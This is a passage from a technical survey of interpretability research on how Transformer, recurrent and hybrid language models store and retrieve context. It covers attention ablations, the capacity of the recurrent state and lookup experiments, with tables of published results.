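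For this task, the positions can store their numbers separately, and the last position can collect them all in two layers and do the calculation alone. The intact model may still exchange information between positions earlier, since the experiment only shows that it doesn't have to. The restricted model kept 71% of the correct answers when multiplying two numbers, but only 31% for *A* − *B* + *C*, which the full model was already poor at.

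Ben-Artzy and Schwartz seem to have found the opposite. When they skipped attention in even very few of the upper layers of Llemma, a mathematical language model, it did no better than chance on simple sums. They suggest that every token in a sum is critical, so the model has to use attention all the way up. But skipping attention also cuts off the start marker and the position's own value vector. Mamidanna and colleagues kept both, and found that blocking the start marker alone severely hurt performance. Since freezing Llemma from layer 16 did little harm, it may have needed attention in the upper layers for reasons unrelated to the other numbers in the sum.

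| What later positions could no longer read properly | Task | When this did little harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All earlier positions | Capital cities, three models | In about the top 30% of layers |
| Example translations | English to French, Llama 7B | From about layer 18 of 32 |
| The whole prompt, including the source sentence | English to French, Llama 7B | Never |
| Everything but the start marker | Adding three numbers, Llama-3-8B | After 17 of 32 layers |

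Arithmetic is also a poor model for word sense in that the meaning of "20" doesn't depend on the other numbers, so there is little reason to mix them into its position. The meaning of "bank" depends on the words around it, and the measurements in Llama show that its state takes in earlier context in the lower layers.

### Context held at commas and articles

A cue that can't get into an earlier word might be stored at a later one that has little content of its own. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much of the preceding text each token's hidden states preserve. They combined one token's states from all layers into a single vector *e<sub>i</sub>* and trained a copy of the language model to reconstruct everything before that token. The score is the reconstruction loss:

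$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \dots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

A low value means that the text is easy to recover. In all the OPT, Phi and Llama models examined, the lowest values were at determiners, such as "the", and punctuation. Nouns had some of the highest values.

By this measure, the comma in "the bank of the river, which" would tend to hold more of the phrase than "bank" or "river". Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that models use such tokens to aggregate context, but next-token prediction may also explain this more simply. After "the", a model has to predict a noun, which can depend on the whole preceding text. After a noun, the next token is often a preposition or a comma, and the nearest words may be enough to predict it. A state at "the" would then be rich in context because predicting the noun requires it, whether or not later positions attend to that state.

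To show that the tokens matter, the researchers deleted them from the input.

| Llama 3 8B, accuracy | Exam questions (MMLU) | Facts in long texts (BABILong) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original text | 43.0% | 38.8% |
| Without punctuation | 41.9% | 35.9% |
| Without articles | 41.5% | 38.9% |
| Without common function words | 36.5% | 33.1% |
| Only tokens that GPT-4o judged safe to delete | 40.3% | 36.0% |

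Most deletions lowered accuracy, but this is weak evidence that the deleted tokens store context. Text without function words is unusual and sometimes ambiguous, so the model may be worse at processing it. Removing the articles made no difference on the long texts, although articles should be among the best stores of context. A better test would be to leave the commas in place and block later positions from attending to them. Yamakoshi and colleagues used interventions to trace a cue through a comma, but in ALBERT, which attends in both directions.

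Each position also seems to hold a limited amount of information. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, estimated the information in the hidden states of Llama 3.2-1B. They ran the model on 262,144 texts and took the states at the 1st, 2nd, 4th and so on up to the 1,024th token. For each layer and position, they trained a network to encode the states as low-entropy binary strings and reconstruct the states from those strings.

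The entropy grew as more text preceded the token, then levelled off. In deeper layers, it levelled off later and at a higher value. Cho and colleagues conclude that each layer has a fixed bandwidth and discards or distorts whatever exceeds it. The evidence is indirect, because entropy measures how much the states vary between texts, not how much of each text they contain. The entropy could also level off because distant words stop being useful for predicting the next one. Under either explanation, a single comma could not replace the text before it. The cache avoids this limit by keeping a separate entry for each token, which models with a fixed-size memory can't do.

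### Do value vectors in deep layers need context?

In a standard model, each cached key and value comes from a hidden state that contains context. In *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the values need that context. They trained new models in which the last third of the layers look up each token's value in a table. In those layers, "bank" has the same value vector in every sentence, much like an embedding, but its key and the queries of tokens attending to it still depend on context.

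In a model with 780 million parameters, the new design lowered the prediction loss from 0.722 to 0.714 bits per byte with the same amount of computation, and raised the average score on 21 benchmarks from 0.260 to 0.272. When both designs were instead trained on the same 100 billion tokens, the new one did better on 16 of the 21 benchmarks.

The tables give the model many extra parameters, which may account for the improvement. A version without tables, which computed the values from the ordinary token embeddings, scored about the same as the standard model, with a loss of 0.719 and a benchmark average of 0.259. The safer conclusion is that the models did no worse when the deep values contained no context.

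The lower layers did need their own values. Using the first layer's values in every layer of a smaller, 12-layer model raised its loss from 0.854 to 0.872, while using them only in the last four layers lowered it to 0.849. In the larger model, using them in every layer cut the score for finding answers in a passage from 0.396 to 0.230.

When such a model processes "the river bank was", a later word can get the riverside sense from the value of "bank" in the first two thirds of the layers, where values still contain context. In the last third, the value represents only the word "bank" without its context. This fits the early peak in sense separation in Llama and the finding that later positions can often stop attending to earlier ones well before the top layer.

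Context can still affect the output in the last third through the keys. Suppose one head attends to financial words. It might give "bank" a weight of 0.6 when the key reflects the financial sense and 0.1 when it reflects the riverside sense. If the value is (1, 1) in both cases, "bank" contributes (0.6, 0.6) to the head's output in the first case and (0.1, 0.1) in the second. Later layers can use this difference, so the stored state at "bank" still matters even though it affects only the attention weight.

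He and colleagues trained their models with this restriction from the start, so the models could learn to pass on context in earlier layers or through the keys. An existing Llama model may well rely on context in the values of its deep layers. Researchers could measure how much by replacing each of those values with the token's average value over many texts, as Mamidanna and colleagues did with hidden states.

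## Recurrent and state-space models, which keep context in a fixed-size state

A recurrent model without attention has no key-value cache. Whatever it knows about the earlier text has to be in the state it carries from one token to the next, so these models show how much context a state can hold on its own. *StateX* (2025) gives their general form:

$$S_t = f_{\text{update}}(S_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = f_{\text{query}}(S_t, x_t)$$

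Here *x<sub>t</sub>* is the vector for the current token, *S<sub>t</sub>* is the state after reading it, and *y<sub>t</sub>* is the layer's output. The state is the same size after ten tokens as after ten thousand, whereas a Transformer's cache grows with every token.

Linear attention is one of the simplest modern versions. As Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, explain, it computes queries, keys and values as ordinary attention does, but adds all the key-value pairs into one table:

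$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = S_t^{\top} q_t$$

Suppose keys have two numbers and values have one. Storing 5 under the key (1, 0) and 3 under (0, 1) gives the state (5, 3), and the query (1, 0) correctly returns 5. If the model then stores 10 under (0.6, 0.8), the state becomes (11, 11), and the same query returns 11 instead of 5. A cache would have stored the three values separately. Newer designs reduce this interference by letting old content fade or by correcting what is already stored under a key. State-space models, such as Mamba, use similar updates.

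### Ambiguous words in an LSTM

Aina, Gulordava and Boleda (2019), in *Putting words in context*, tested what information such states hold about ambiguous words. They used an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of the previous state it keeps. The network had three layers reading forwards and three reading backwards, and they trained it to predict each English word from the words on both sides.

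For the meaning in context, they used sentences in which people had suggested substitutes for a word. "Show" had substitutes such as "demonstrate" in one sentence, "program" in another and "exhibition" in a third. Averaging the embeddings of the substitutes gave a target vector for the meaning in that sentence. One set of probes had to produce this vector from the LSTM's hidden state, and another had to produce the word's own embedding. The scores are cosine similarities to the target:

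| Input | Word's own embedding | Average of its substitutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The embedding itself, without a probe | 1 | 0.45 |
| Hidden state, layer 1 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Hidden state, layer 2 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Hidden state, layer 3 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| States on either side of the word, layer 1 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| States on either side of the word, layer 3 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

The hidden states preserved the word itself better than its meaning in context, but information about the word decreased in higher layers while information about its contextual meaning stayed almost constant. Layer 3 has half as many numbers as the others, which may explain part of its drop. The last two rows use the forward state just before the word and the backward state just after it, from which the LSTM predicts the word. Results for these states improved towards the top layer. Aina and colleagues conclude that the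 lower layers mostly process the word just read and the upper ones predict. Liu and colleagues later found much the same in Llama 2.

The rise from 0.45 to 0.61 overstates what context added. The embedding scored 0.45 when compared directly with the target, while the hidden states had a trained probe. A probe trained on the embedding alone could have learned which substitutes people usually offer for "show", and might well have scored above 0.45. The states on either side of the word are better evidence because they contain only context.

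The probes' outputs were also less similar to the intended meaning when that meaning was further from the word's embedding (correlation 0.62). For "company" in "we needed other company than our own", the probe's output was closest to "firm" and "corporation". So the LSTM's states held a good deal of context, but often not enough to override a word's usual meaning.

### How many bits a state needs

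Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved a limit on what any fixed-size state can do. A state of *b* bits can take 2<sup>*b*</sup> different values. If a model has to copy a text after reading it, each value leads to one output, so the model can copy at most 2<sup>*b*</sup> different texts. There are *V<sup>n</sup>* possible texts of *n* tokens from a vocabulary of size *V*, so copying all of them requires

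$$b \ge n \log_2 V$$

With a 10-bit state, for example, a model could copy at most 1,024 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or 0.2%.

Word sense needs far less. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the minimum numbers of bits are:

| What the state has to preserve | Bits |
| --- | --- |
| Which of two equally common senses *Schlange* has | 1 |
| The senses of 20 such nouns | 20 |
| 20 arbitrary tokens | 312 |
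| 1,000 arbitrary tokens | about 15,600 |

A single bit is enough only once the model has read both the noun and the cue. If *Kasse* comes first, a left-to-right model has to remember something about shops until *Schlange* appears, without knowing which noun is coming. But it often needs to remember only the general topic, not the exact words.

Real states are also large. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers could store at least 2,000 arbitrary tokens, and ordinary text takes fewer bits per token because much of it is predictable. The proof therefore guarantees failure only for long texts, and experiments are needed to find out how models handle shorter ones.

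### Copying and looking things up

Jelassi and colleagues trained Transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy random letters. On strings of up to 300 letters, the Transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the Mamba models. When they trained the models on strings of at most 50 letters and tested them on longer ones, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost immediately, while the Transformers' fell gradually.

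The researchers then compared Mamba with Pythia models trained on the same text. Given a phone book of 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia model (410 million parameters) found the right number more often than the largest Mamba (2.8 billion). The smallest Pythia was also far better at copying passages of ordinary text, although the large Mamba models had enough bits to store them. When they shuffled the words, which makes a passage harder to compress, the largest Mamba copied none of the 300-token passages correctly.

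One variation made the task easy for recurrent models. Normally the model read a string, then received a short piece of it and had to continue from there, so it had to remember the whole string. When the piece came first, Mamba and the LSTM handled without errors strings much longer than those in training. They only had to remember what to look for.

Later work has shown that some of the gap comes from training. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) found that recurrent models are very sensitive to the learning rate, and that tuning it carefully drastically improved their results on a lookup task. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025), a Mamba-2 model trained to copy 50 to 100 tokens had an accuracy of 0.27 on 300 tokens. Passing states between training sequences, so that the model didn't always start from an empty state,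 raised this to 0.47 without enlarging the state.

Lindqvist and Orvieto measured the capacity directly. Their models read pairs of arbitrary tokens, then received the first token of a pair and had to give the second. The number of pairs they recalled grew in proportion to the size of the state, at about one pair for every 32 numbers. Each token came from a set of 4,096, so a pair contains 24 bits, while 32 numbers hold 512 bits even at 16 bits each. The models therefore failed long before the state reached its storage limit. Accuracy fell smoothly as the number of pairs increased, which suggests interference like that in the example with three keys.

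Even so, a single layer can recall many pairs. With a state of roughly 130,000 numbers, the size of one layer's state in their language models, the best design recalled 3,442 of 4,096 pairs after training on the task. One layer of the much larger Llama 2 7B caches about 130,000 numbers for every 16 tokens.

Ordinary language-model training left much of this capacity unused. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained four linear-attention models and a standard Transformer, each with about 340 million parameters, and compared their losses (lower is better) when a rare word appeared for the second time, at least 512 tokens after the first:

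| Word just before the rare word | Extra loss of the linear-attention models |
| --- | --- |
| A different one from the first time | 0.02 to 0.20 |
| The same one as the first time | 0.52 to 0.85 |

All the models predicted a repeated word better when the word before it was also the same, but the Transformer gained much more from this. The linear-attention models were nearly as good as the Transformer at predicting that a word would recur, but much worse at retrieving exactly what it had followed. Repeating sentences within the training texts, and giving more weight to predictions that benefit from distant context, closed their long-distance gap with the normally trained Transformer but made general language modelling slightly worse.

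### Removing attention from hybrid models

Many recent language models are hybrids, with a few attention layers among many recurrent ones. Qwen3.5, for instance, has one attention layer for every three recurrent layers. Researchers can disable either kind and see what the model loses.

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, removed attention from two RecurrentGemma models and Jamba, then tested whether they could find a fact hidden in a long, irrelevant text. Without attention, the models never succeeded, even when the prompt gave the text and the question twice. Keeping about 15% of the attention heads was enough for near-perfect retrieval. Removing all attention lowered Jamba's score by only 6.6 points on GLUE, a set of basic language-understanding tests, but by about 42 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

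Difficulty with lookup explains the MMLU result better than a loss of knowledge does (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025, *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*). To answer an MMLU question, a model has to look up the letter next to the right option. When Bick, Xing and Gu disabled nine attention heads in the hybrid Zamba2-7B, its MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9% (guessing gets 25%), but its score on tests that need knowledge and little lookup stayed at 70%.

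Researchers also copied Llama-3.1-8B layer by layer into a model with only state-space layers, which scored 33% on MMLU. Putting back one of Llama's attention layers raised the score to 50%, while putting back most of the others instead barely changed it or lowered it. So recurrent models may lack a narrow skill that a few attention heads can supply.

### What the recurrent state contributes

Removing attention shows what a hybrid can't do without it, but not what the recurrent state holds. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, let hybrids read a context, then kept either the attention cache or the recurrent state and reset the other before asking a question. These are the scores for Qwen3.5-4B:

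| Task | Both kept | Only the recurrent state | Only the cache |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find a value in a small dictionary | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| Give the item at a position in a list | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Answer in the language requested | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Answer in the style of a given character | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.14 |

Storing which of the 18 languages it was takes about 4 bits. But the state's limited capacity can't explain the zeros, because the recurrent state also failed with very short dictionaries and lists. The model had apparently learned during training to use attention for exact lookup.

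In another test, Qwen3.5-4B was given lists of related words, such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", and asked whether a related word that was absent, such as "sleep", was in the list. With only the recurrent state, it wrongly answered yes for 87% of these lists, but for only 10% of lists unrelated to the word in question. With only the cache, it never made this mistake. The recurrent state preserved the topic of the list but not its exact words. The topic is often enough to determine the meaning of an ambiguous word, such as German *Schlange*, which can mean "snake" or "queue". Researchers could check this by keeping only the recurrent state after *die Schlange an der Kasse* ("the queue at the checkout") and asking for a translation.

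Resetting half of a model's memory is unnatural, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. Qwen3.5-4B then always took the dictionary value from the context that supplied the cache and the language from the context that supplied the state. Falcon-H1-34B did both in only about 71% of cases.

In hybrid models, attention also depends on the recurrent layers to determine what to look up. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave such models a dictionary of eight entries and asked for the value of one. In Qwen3.5-9B, removing only the first recurrent layer cut accuracy to 0.05, although every attention layer was intact. They then took two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions and copied the recurrent states of layers 16 to 18 from one to the other just before the last token. In 99% of cases,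 the model answered the question from the prompt that supplied the states. The states specified which of the eight entries to look up, which takes only 3 bits, and the attention layer above them found the value.

But the division isn't absolute. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, studied the recurrent layers after a hybrid's last attention layer, which have no later attention layer to do the lookup. The model's input was a story in which a ball belonged to Alice and Alice was in the garden, and its task was to output the ball's location. Kale and colleagues replaced those layers' memory with the memory from a story in which Alice was in the kitchen. As a control, they used the memory from an otherwise identical story in which Alice was still in the garden.

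In four of seven hybrids, the kitchen version raised the odds of "kitchen" over "garden", by a factor of 2.7 in Nemotron-H and by less in the others. This rarely changed the answer, because attention had already put "garden" well ahead. But the effect shows that a recurrent state can store who is where and that later layers can read it, so Michalak and Abreu's conclusion that retrieval belongs exclusively to attention doesn't hold for every hybrid. RecurrentGemma-9B, one of the models they tested, was among the three that showed no effect. This may be because its state doesn't store values under keys, but that wouldn't explain the other two, which have the same kind of memory as Nemotron-H.
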